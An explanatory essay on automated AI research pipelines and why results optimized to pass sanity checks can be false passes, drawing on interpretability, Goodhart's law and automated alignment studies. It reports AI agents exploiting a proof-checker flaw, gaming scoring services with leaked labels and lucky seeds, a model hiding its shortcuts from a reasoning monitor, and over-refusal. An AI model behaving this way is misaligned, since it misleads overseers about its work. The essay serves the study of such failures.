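# Research pipelines optimized to pass standard sanity checks

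## What is a sanity check, and what changes when a research pipeline is rewarded for passing it?

In machine learning research, a sanity check is a standard test that a sound result should pass and at least some unsound results fail. Researchers use these checks to catch empty findings before anyone builds on them. AI agents now do a growing share of this research. A research pipeline is a system of AI agents that repeatedly proposes, runs, scores and revises research with little human input. Its designers can build the usual checks into the loop, so that the pipeline keeps results that pass and revises the rest. This probably improves the average result, but a wrong result can also survive because it happens to satisfy the checks, which is a false pass. The problem is especially difficult in interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by its internal computations,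 because researchers there rarely have known correct answers to compare against.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of the same name that does interpretability research. In one investigation, the pipeline studied how language models handle other people's mistaken beliefs. Suppose a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. A model may wrongly answer Los Angeles when asked where the final really is, or New Jersey when asked where James thinks it is. In Pythia-1B, a small open language model, the pipeline traced the ability to answer such questions correctly to four attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. One head helps the model report James's belief, and the other three help it report the fact.

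Before the pipeline could report a set of heads as the mechanism, switching the set off had to meet four conditions:

- Accuracy on the relevant kind of question falls by at least 0.30.
- The fall exceeds the average fall from 20 random sets of the same number of heads by two standard deviations.
- Accuracy on the other belief question, and on plain factual questions, falls by no more than 0.10.
- Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, stays within 1.05 times its normal value.

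The heads in Pythia-1B met the conditions. Without the belief-reporting head, accuracy at reporting James's belief fell from 0.86 to 0.34, while perplexity rose only from 7.96 to 8.05. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so the model now mostly gave the true fact instead. Without the other three heads, accuracy on the factual question fell from 0.78 to 0.21. Comparable heads appeared in two other model families. Not every model met the conditions, since the pipeline recorded no clean localization in a smaller Pythia model.

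There is no evidence in these numbers that the belief heads are wrong. But the pipeline sends failed work back for revision and retests it, so a reader has to decide how much weight to give a result that passes every check.

### What interpretability researchers look for

The belief heads form a simple circuit, a small set of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. One much-studied circuit is in GPT-2 Small, an older language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Human researchers have attributed this skill to 18 attention heads in six functional groups, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026).

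Researchers usually test such a claim with activation patching. They run the model on the original sentence and on a variant, such as one with a different name. They then copy one component's activation (its internal output) from the variant run into the original run and check whether the prediction changes. If it does, the component carries something that the answer depends on. Switching a component off entirely, as the Mechanist pipeline did, is a related but blunter intervention. Both depend on the comparison the researcher picks, so a different variant sentence can lead to a different conclusion about the same component.

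A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that learns to rewrite an activation *x* as a weighted sum, *x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, in which nearly all the weights *a* are zero for any given input. Each direction *d* is a feature, and people try to name it by looking at the inputs that activate it. In another case study, the pipeline of Wang and colleagues used an SAE for Evo2, a model of DNA sequences, and picked out a feature associated with alpha-helices, a common shape in proteins. Turning that feature up raised the predicted helical content of the resulting proteins from 43.8% to 56.6%, while turning up a random feature gave 43.2%. The comparison with a random feature is a small sanity check, and researchers have harsher ones, such as running the whole SAE analysis on a network with random weights.

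### Randomize the model and see whether the explanation notices

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the field's classic example of a sanity check. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input image that mattered for a network's classification. The simplest version takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would move if that pixel changed slightly. Researchers had proposed many refinements that produced cleaner pictures, and had judged them largely by eye.

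Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency map at each step. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed greatly. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images, so if its maps looked like those of a properly trained network, they could not be explaining how images relate to labels. The paper applies the same reasoning to CT scans, where an explanation that stays the same after diagnoses are assigned at random cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

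Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM. Their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Some other methods had mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in a photograph after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but a correlation that took positive and negative signs into account dropped to zero almost at once. Such methods roughly multiply the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible whatever the gradient is. Some of the saliency maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

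The paper offered the tests as a way to "rule out" methods for particular tasks, and described itself as a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods". This caution was warranted, because a method can pass both tests without explaining anything. For example, a program that converts a network's weights into a meaningless pattern of colored dots would pass, because the dots would change if the weights were replaced or the network were trained on shuffled labels.

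Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, draws on later work by Yona and Greenfeld to point out that failing the weight test may reflect a particular combination of method, task and network architecture, so it doesn't prove that the method ignores weights in general. She adds that the two checks are not exhaustive. These limitations did little harm when people applied the tests to saliency methods that had not been designed to pass them.

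### The loop

A research pipeline can do something close to that. The simplest version is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built around a small language-model training program. According to the guide *karpathy/autoresearch*, an agent makes a change to the program, such as a different architecture or batch size, and trains the model for exactly five minutes. It then scores the model on validation text, which is text outside the training data. If the score improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it reverts to the previous version. It then repeats the process, running about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

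Mechanist has the same basic structure with more components. One agent proposes hypotheses using a database of about 13,000 interpretability studies, and another designs and runs the experiments. A verification agent examines the data and metrics, traces reported numbers back to completed experiments, and tests whether supported conclusions hold under a different method, dataset or model. If the work falls short, an iteration agent combines the verification agent's feedback with a review by a different AI model and returns the hypothesis or the experiment for revision. The cycle ends when the conclusions are judged sufficiently reliable and robust, or when the revision budget runs out. The pipeline also stores reviewer feedback from each round for use in the next.

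### Score, gate and audit

A test can enter a loop like this in three roles, and the value of a pass depends heavily on the role.

When the test is used as a score, the loop tries to improve that score. Autoresearch uses validation text this way. The score is a good guide to which change to try next, but it somewhat overstates the final model's performance. Although the model never trains on the validation text, the loop tests changes against it a hundred times in a night. A change that does nothing will sometimes look like a small gain on that particular text, and the loop will keep it.

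A test used as a gate stops results that fail. In its practical guide to such loops, the company Software Mansion recommends giving the agent both a benchmark to improve and a suite of tests, so that it can discard changes that break correctness. Mechanist's verification stage is also a gate. Every result that gets through a gate has passed, so the pass can't help a reader tell those results apart. The reader needs to know how many tries a wrong result had. Suppose a check wrongly passes one unsound result in 20. Someone who tests a single unsound result runs a 5% risk of a false pass. A pipeline that makes up to 20 independent unsound attempts, and stops at the first pass, runs a risk of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though the check is just as strict. Real attempts are not independent, and a pipeline that responds to specific objections might have a lower risk if it fixes the underlying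 fault, or a higher one if it fixes only the symptom that the check detects.

When the test is used as an audit, it runs once, after the result is final, and the pipeline never receives the score. The risk then stays at 5% if the pipeline had no way to prepare for the test.

A visible check is one that the pipeline has information about or receives scores from, so it can select results that pass. A withheld test is one whose content, and ideally whose existence, reviewers keep from the pipeline until the result is final. A test is not withheld just because it is run only once. The Mechanist pipeline located its belief heads and validated them on the same 227 propositions, and reserved 149 others to test an intervention that amplifies the heads when a question requires them. The intervention produced a net accuracy gain of 8.8 points in Pythia-1B. This is better evidence than a gain on the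 original propositions would have been, but the reserved set was never withheld, because the pipeline had assembled both sets itself. The gain also supports the original claim about the heads only indirectly.

Publishing a test's answers can also expose them to the system being tested. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on the model Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations of circuit components with those of human experts on six published tasks. The agent appeared competitive with the experts. But the underlying model showed signs of having memorized at least one of the published analyses, and it could infer others from superficial cues, even though the agent had received no scores from the comparison.

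### How much research already runs this way

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which measured its own use of AI. Its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's main internal platform. Humans were involved in every measured area, so most of this work does not amount to a fully autonomous pipeline. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, and this risk is a weakness both in the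 estimate and in research pipelines that rely on automated checks.

Agents are uneven at interpretability research, so how good they seem can depend on which check a reviewer looks at. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 20 research tasks with sparse autoencoders, ten agent configurations came close to an expert baseline at distinguishing concepts in a model's activations. They remained well behind it at causal steering, which means using what they found to change the model's behavior.

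Sanity checks may still be mostly effective when the pipeline has access to them. A pipeline that has to beat 20 random controls does at least run them, and if the checks are broad enough, the easiest way to pass them all may be to get the right answer. How much should a reviewer believe a result when the pipeline had every opportunity to select for passing those checks, and how much would a test withheld from it add?

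## How can a false result pass every known check?

No practical list of checks stops every false claim. Suppose each complete attempt to support the same false claim, perhaps with a different dataset or a rewritten program, passes the whole list with probability *p*. The earlier calculation for 20 independent attempts extends to any number *N*. All *N* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

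Suppose *p* is 0.02. This is a fairly strict list, equivalent to four independent checks that each let through about 38% of false results. Even so, a false claim has about an even chance of passing within 35 attempts, and about a 95% chance within 150. At autoresearch's pace of 12 experiments an hour, 150 attempts take half a day. To keep the risk at 2% over 150 attempts, the list could let through only about one false attempt in 7,400.

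### What a pass is worth

Readers usually see the claim that passed and not the attempts that failed. The chance that the claim is true also depends on what share of the claims the pipeline tests are true. Suppose 10% are true, and a true claim passes a single attempt 90% of the time. Then out of 1,000 claims, 100 are true and 900 are false.

| What the claim has passed | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Chance that a passing claim is true |
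|---|---|---|---|
| The list, in a single attempt | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| The list, at least once in 150 attempts | 100 | 857 | 10% |
| The list in 150 attempts, then a withheld test that 2% of the surviving false claims pass | 90 | 17 | 84% |
| The list in 150 attempts, then a withheld test that half of the surviving false claims pass | 90 | 428 | 17% |

If a claim has a 10% chance of being true, a pass on a single attempt raises that chance to about 83%, but a pass leaves it at about 10% when each claim gets 150 attempts.

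Withholding one test and running it only on the final result can restore most of the evidential value that a pass lost through repeated attempts. The test must be run only once, because repeated runs would bring the problem back. With these numbers, it must also catch about nine in ten of the false claims that passed the known checks before a claim that passes is more likely to be true than false. A test that catches half of them is nearly useless, even if reviewers keep it secret.

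A withheld test must differ in kind from the visible checks. Otherwise, a false claim that passed those checks may pass the withheld test for the same reason. Using a second AI reviewer doesn't guarantee this difference. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used language models both to verify exploits and to review submissions, and they warn that the verifiers' and reviewers' errors may be correlated.

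The table depends on several assumptions:

- A tenth of the claims are true.
- Every attempt at a true claim passes with probability 0.9 and every attempt at a false claim with probability 0.02, whatever happened in earlier attempts.
- In the last three rows, the pipeline makes 150 attempts at every claim, and the reader learns only that at least one passed.
- True claims pass the withheld test 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the list's errors, except in the last row.

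The assumption that attempts are independent is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. At one extreme, 2% of false claims might pass on every attempt and the rest never. Extra attempts would then do no harm, and a claim that passed would be about 85% likely to be true even after 150 attempts. Revisions that fix only symptoms would make a pass less reliable than the table suggests. The results also depend on the share of claims that are true. If half were true, a claim that passed would be 98% likely to be true after one attempt and 51% likely after 150.

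Much of the problem is also that readers don't know about the failed attempts. Under the table's assumptions, a claim that passes on its first attempt is 83% likely to be true, one that first passes on its second is 34% likely, and one that first passes on its third is only 5% likely, because true claims rarely fail twice. The second and third figures are too low for real research, where early attempts often fail because of ordinary bugs. A log of failures would still be valuable, but according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), typical pipelines don't record the comparisons they discard.

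This reasoning is familiar from medicine. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argued that a finding is less likely to be true when few of the relationships under study are real, when researchers have more freedom in their analysis, and when more teams are chasing a significant result. A single pipeline can have that freedom and also act as the equivalent of many teams. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but found the argument partly circular because its model greatly reduced how much evidence any study could provide. The same objection would apply to using the table above to argue that most pipeline results are false, because its inputs are invented. The table shows only how much weaker the evidence from a pass can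 become while the checks stay the same.

The withheld test serves the same purpose as replication in medicine. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, showed that replication raises the probability that a finding is true. They cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied three or more times replicated consistently.

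### Luck, surface features and gaps

False claims can pass the checks for quite different reasons, which the arithmetic does not distinguish, and a test that catches one kind of false claim may miss another.

The simplest way is by luck, as when autoresearch keeps a useless change that happened to score well. If all attempts are equally worthless and their scores are normally distributed, the best of five scores on average about 1.2 standard deviations above its true value, and the best of 150 about 2.6.

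*The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect in automated research. On 18 classification tasks, AI agents wrote five programs for each of four ideas, such as filtering out some of the input features. The researchers chose the idea whose programs had the best average score and kept its highest-scoring program. On separate data, the kept programs beat the baseline by 0.48 percentage points of accuracy when the agents worked under tight limits, and by 0.80 when they had more freedom. New programs written for the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35 points. More than half of the apparent benefit therefore came from the particular program rather than the idea.

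The kept programs still beat the baseline on the separate data, so the code was worth reusing, but not all of the gain came from the idea. The kept programs' advantage over the fresh ones also varied widely across tasks. It was only about 0.03 points on the median task, and a few tasks accounted for most of the average.

A false claim can also pass because it fits a surface feature of the test. For example, the Mechanist pipeline identified attention heads as helping a model report what James believes. Suppose, for illustration, that every test sentence had named the believed location first and the true one second. A head that favored the first place named would then look like a belief head. Switching it off would lower accuracy on questions about James's belief, and could do so more than switching off random heads, while leaving other answers and ordinary text prediction almost unchanged.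 Sentences that named the true location first would expose the mistake, which new sentences in the original format would miss.

Finally, a false claim can fully satisfy a test that doesn't check the part of the claim that is wrong. Suppose the head handles any statement attributed to a source, including a map or a brochure. It would pass a test about people's beliefs in any order and any wording, because on those questions it behaves exactly as a belief head should. The claim that it specifically tracks beliefs would still be wrong, but to discover this, someone would have to ask about a source that has no beliefs, such as a map that puts the final in Los Angeles.

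A withheld test can be much less informative if even a small share of false claims exploit a gap it shares with the listed checks. Suppose 90% of the false claims that pass the listed checks did so by luck, and these pass the withheld test 2% of the time. The other 10% exploit a shared gap, so they pass the withheld test as often as true claims do. A claim that passes both the listed checks and the withheld test is then about 49% likely to be true, compared with 84% if all the false claims had passed the listed checks by luck.

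### How this relates to Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four variants. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cares about a goal *G* but can observe only a measure *M*, and accepts only the states in which *M* reaches some threshold *c*. For a research pipeline, *G* would be the soundness of a result, *M* its score on the visible checks and *c* the pass mark.

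Luck corresponds to the regressional variant, in which *M* equals *G* plus random noise. Selecting for high *M* therefore selects for high noise as well as high *G*. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this. But the size of the effect is predictable, so a reader can discount it. If the noise and the real differences between attempts are both normally distributed with equal variance, half of the winner's lead over the mean is noise on average.

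In the extremal variant, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between *M* and *G* no longer holds. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, an error that measurements on calmer days would not reveal. Gaps in a list of checks often matter for the same reason. Researchers may have found a check reliable on results that people proposed because they had some reason to believe them. A pipeline that searches thousands of candidates can produce passing results of a kind that people rarely submitted, and the check's record is weak evidence about those results. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and cautions that extremal failures often occur with little or no warning.

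Surface features can lead to more than one variant of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a measure that depends partly on the goal and partly on another factor *X*, which here might be the order of the two places in the sentence. If a pipeline selects results with a helpful *X* but doesn't change *X*, it worsens the regressional effect or produces an extremal one. If it changes *X* to raise the score, for example by rewriting the sentences, the failure is causal because the change breaks the link between the measure and the goal.

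Their last variant, adversarial, covers agents whose goals differ from the regulator's. It also includes the "non-causal cobra effect", in which a regulator rewards an agent based on the measure and the agent's own selection produces regressional or extremal failures. This is close to what happens in an ordinary research pipeline, though the pipeline need not contain an adversary. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and this case seems to support that objection.

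How much harm extra selection does depends on how large the errors can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. In a research pipeline, ordinary noise might add a little to a score, while a bug that leaks the correct answers could add a lot. A longer search would have more chances to exploit the bug and could end with a worse result than a short one.

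### Selection without cheating

All of these failures can happen without any intent to deceive. P-hacking means trying many analyses and reporting the ones that look significant. An agent that picks the test, metric or random seed that clears a threshold is p-hacking "whether or not it represents the act to itself", as *Autonomous Research Agents* puts it. The selection can also happen outside the agent, when the loop that runs it keeps only the attempts that passed, even if each attempt was careful. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) links the risk to how quickly agents can generate and test hypotheses, which makes publishable results much easier to produce.

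Deliberate cheating also happens. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 formal mathematics problems and told them not to cheat, according to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026). They solved 37 in the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw that made the proof checker accept invalid solutions, and within 27 minutes the checker began accepting solutions to the remaining problems. Nine percent of the agents exploited the flaw deliberately, and another 5% joined in after hesitating. A further 24% refused, and some of those reported the others. The remaining 62% never noticed. Some agents could recognize this cheating and report it, but when a false result survives only through selection, every agent could be honest and unaware that anything is wrong.

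Huang and colleagues gave 17 language models 38 tasks without telling them to exploit the scoring. The models gained credit through an exploit in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks, but in only 2.9% of runs on tasks that asked for a specific working program. The definition of an exploit doesn't depend on intent, so these figures may include both runs where the model knew it was exploiting the scoring and runs where it didn't.

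More honest models would solve only part of this problem. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But the arithmetic above still applies to an honest agent that makes 150 attempts.

### When a fault moves out of view

Pressure to pass a check can also change where a fault shows up without removing it. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a language model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

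*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would therefore have seen a large improvement while the behavior probably got worse. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors so that the reasoning remains useful for detecting problems, according to a passage of the safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

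The penalty changed the model's weights during training, whereas a research pipeline may leave its models unchanged and select among their results. Both reward results according to what the check can detect. If an AI reviewer sent back every draft that mentioned discarding a random seed, fewer of the surviving drafts would mention it, whether or not the agents had stopped discarding seeds.

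## What did automated alignment researchers do when scored on known benchmarks?

Two 2026 studies from Anthropic's Fellows Program automated alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers let AI agents try hundreds of ideas against benchmarks the agents knew about, then tested the winning ideas elsewhere. The agents trained models instead of explaining them, so a bad result was easier to expose than a wrong circuit would be, because researchers could give the trained model new questions and count its mistakes.

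### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The task is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong model had four billion.

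The agents tried to raise the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the wrong labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 65% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.25.

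The main task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

The agents never had the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and see how each method did. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. They found that a cap suppressed the resulting abuses only when it was as tight as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work, because under looser caps the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully.

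To test how much of the 0.97 was real progress, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied two of the best methods to math and coding tasks, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline for code. The second best scored 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code. So most of the best method's gain was real, at least on small models, but the second-best method's high score on chat did not predict its harm on code.

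The researchers also tried a method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, but its 0.5-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78 on chat, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The tested method estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences between two answers, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit these preferences properly. They also report that the agents' ideas generally tended to exploit structure specific to the models and datasets the agents started with.

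Some ideas exploited structure that had nothing to do with the research problem. The researchers disqualified several kinds of shortcut:

- using accidental regularities in a dataset to guess its labels
- working out the labels by a route that bypassed both teacher and student
- repeatedly selecting lucky random seeds
- recovering some test labels from the scoring service's responses

None of the researchers had predicted these, and when they patched the environment the agents found new ones.

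The dataset shortcuts are especially hard to catch with new test data. Each dataset had a second test split from a different source or difficulty level, and on math and coding the shortcuts worked on that split too. On math, one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. That pattern can easily hold for harder problems as well. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets instead of a second split.

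### Ten failures, with a hidden benchmark and an audit

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed that advice on a larger scale. They studied ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving up a correct answer to agree with the user), jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request because it is disguised) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output). An earlier version from August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, has the same results for the comparisons described here. The later version claims somewhat less, both in its title and in saying that the agents' methods "largely" preserve a model's general capability.

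For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a way of training a small open model that would reduce the failure. They made roughly 150 attempts per failure, each with about 30 minutes on one GPU. They posted their results and code to a shared forum, where a leaderboard ranked every method.

The agents knew the names of three to five benchmarks for each failure and the model's starting score on each, but they never saw the scored questions. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

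*c* = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and it dropped to zero if any benchmark failed to improve, which made it hard to win by doing well on only one. In a side experiment on sycophancy, the agents could use only a basic form of training. The best method closed 37.0% of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.1% on another, and its overall score was 4.5%.

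The evaluator also disqualified any method whose trained model did clearly worse than the original on general knowledge, school math or following instructions.

Before training, the agent wrote a "mini-paper" that described the method, its motivation and its data, with no results. The system later posted this text unchanged beside the score, so the agent could not invent a rationale to fit the outcome. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden steps, such as using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. Another checked that the code did what the mini-paper described. These measures probably prevent much misreporting, and they leave a record of failed attempts, which typical pipelines lack. But they do little about selection pressure, because the top result on the leaderboard is still the best of about 150, even when every method is described honestly.

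The study used a hidden benchmark for each failure to guard against selection. The benchmark data sat under a separate user account, and the operating system prevented the agents' programs from reading it. The agents received no scores from the hidden benchmarks, but it is less clear whether they knew these benchmarks existed. The main text states that the agents' briefing never mentioned a hidden benchmark, while an appendix states that the briefing included a note that one would retest the method.

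Chen and colleagues chose each hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the visible ones, but with different material. The degree of difference varied a lot. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was a new set of games from a benchmark the agents were already optimizing, while for prompt injection it was a new setting in which the model used tools. Passing a hidden benchmark therefore does not show that a fix works across mechanisms. For example, a model that lies under pressure and one that lies because it was told to are deceptive for different reasons, and the researchers deliberately did not test whether a fix for one would work on the other.

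They used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the top few methods on the leaderboard to examine further, so it served as a validation set for that choice. Choosing the best of three methods is much less likely to favor a lucky one than choosing the best of 150, but it still can. The final test therefore used Petri, an open-source auditing tool that played no part in the selection. In a Petri audit, one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for several turns, trying to provoke the bad behavior. A judge then scores the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

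The selected methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap on the visible benchmarks. Reward hacking here means pursuing a proxy for a goal instead of what the user wants. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This comparison avoids the best-of-three problem because the researchers did not use the hidden scores to pick those ten methods. If the methods had no real effect and each had an even chance of looking better, all ten would look better about once in a thousand times. The selected methods also improved on the untrained model in almost every Petri comparison, and the gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

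The agents also did better than people, though the comparison favored the agents. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Luck is unlikely to fully explain the agents' result, at least for deception, where Anthropic reports that they closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs.

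### One visible benchmark or several

The result on the hidden benchmarks could mean that the agents naturally look for real fixes, or that the breadth of the visible benchmarks forced them to. To find out, Chen and colleagues ran teams that received a score from only one benchmark.

In the prompt injection experiment, one team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the team could see. It made the model slightly worse on a second benchmark (−11.9%) and hardly changed it on a third (2.0%), both of which the ordinary teams would have seen. The method would have scored zero under the ordinary scoring rule.

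However, a chart in the August version by Chen and colleagues shows that the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark. A reviewer who relied on that benchmark alone would have concluded that the method generalized very well, and would have missed a failure that the ordinary visible checks would have caught. For prompt injection, success on the hidden benchmark also can't show that several visible benchmarks were necessary, because a method developed on only one visible benchmark succeeded there too.

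The jailbreak experiment was larger and its results were clearer. Three teams of eight agents each received scores from a different benchmark: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. They scored 453 methods in total. Every team improved on its own benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then ran each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team had not seen. Each winning method improved on one of them and got worse on two, with an average change within 0.03 points of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

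By contrast, when the ordinary team received scores from HarmBench and two sets of attacks from JailbreakBench, its top method also improved the model's results on StrongREJECT, which was hidden from that team. This is fairly good evidence that breadth matters, and it supports the argument that open checks may be enough if they are broad enough. The researchers tried this experiment on only two of the ten failures and did not test how results change as the number of benchmarks rises from one to three, so it is unclear how many are enough. They conclude that it is hard to predict which benchmark will lead to a general fix, and recommend using as many as possible.

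The jailbreak teams' results also show that a narrow score can reward excessive refusal, since a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing almost everything. The researchers had a gate that rejected methods that produced such models. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 28.6%. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. Without the gate, the leaderboard would have favored the rejected methods, even though some of their models complied with as few as 6% of harmless requests.

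### From the middle of the leaderboard to the top

Even with several visible benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues took methods from different positions on the leaderboard and ran 100 Petri audits on each. They included only methods that passed the capability gate and had a positive overall score.

| Position by visible score | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
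|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Results improved a lot from the bottom to the middle of the leaderboard but barely changed from the middle to the top. For deception, the winner was slightly worse than the middle method, though well within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the winner improved on the untrained model by 6.6 points and the middle method by 6.2.

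Chen and colleagues suggest three possible explanations but have not run the experiments that would distinguish them. The visible benchmarks may induce only limited general improvement, after which further gains on them no longer correspond to anything Petri measures. The small models may already be about as safe as 30 minutes of training can make them. Or there may be no plateau, and the returns may be diminishing in a way that four methods per failure are too few to show.

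Luck could also explain part of the winner's lead on the visible benchmarks, although the researchers chose among the top few methods themselves, which should have reduced this effect.

All of these explanations have much the same practical consequence for a reviewer. In this study, the visible score helped distinguish poor methods from decent ones, but a lead among the better methods was weak evidence of a safer model. The lowest-scoring deception method improved on every visible benchmark and passed the capability gate, yet the audit found its model significantly more deceptive than the untrained one. This was a false pass, although the method's small score gave some reason to doubt it.

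In a separate experiment, the researchers reran two of the searches with a filter that let an agent train a method only if an AI judge rated the idea as surprising. On sycophancy, the filter raised the best visible score from 23% to 34% of the gap, while the ordinary search eventually reached only 26%. But the filtered search's method did worse under the Petri audit, where it was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, both searches reached 41% on the visible benchmarks, but the filtered search's method was far safer under Petri. Two methods with the same visible score can therefore differ greatly on a test nobody optimized for. One filtered search for each failure is too few to tell much about whether novelty helps.

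### Costs just inside the limit

A search for high scores does not penalize damage that is too small for a gate to detect. The capability gate rejected a method only if the confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass.

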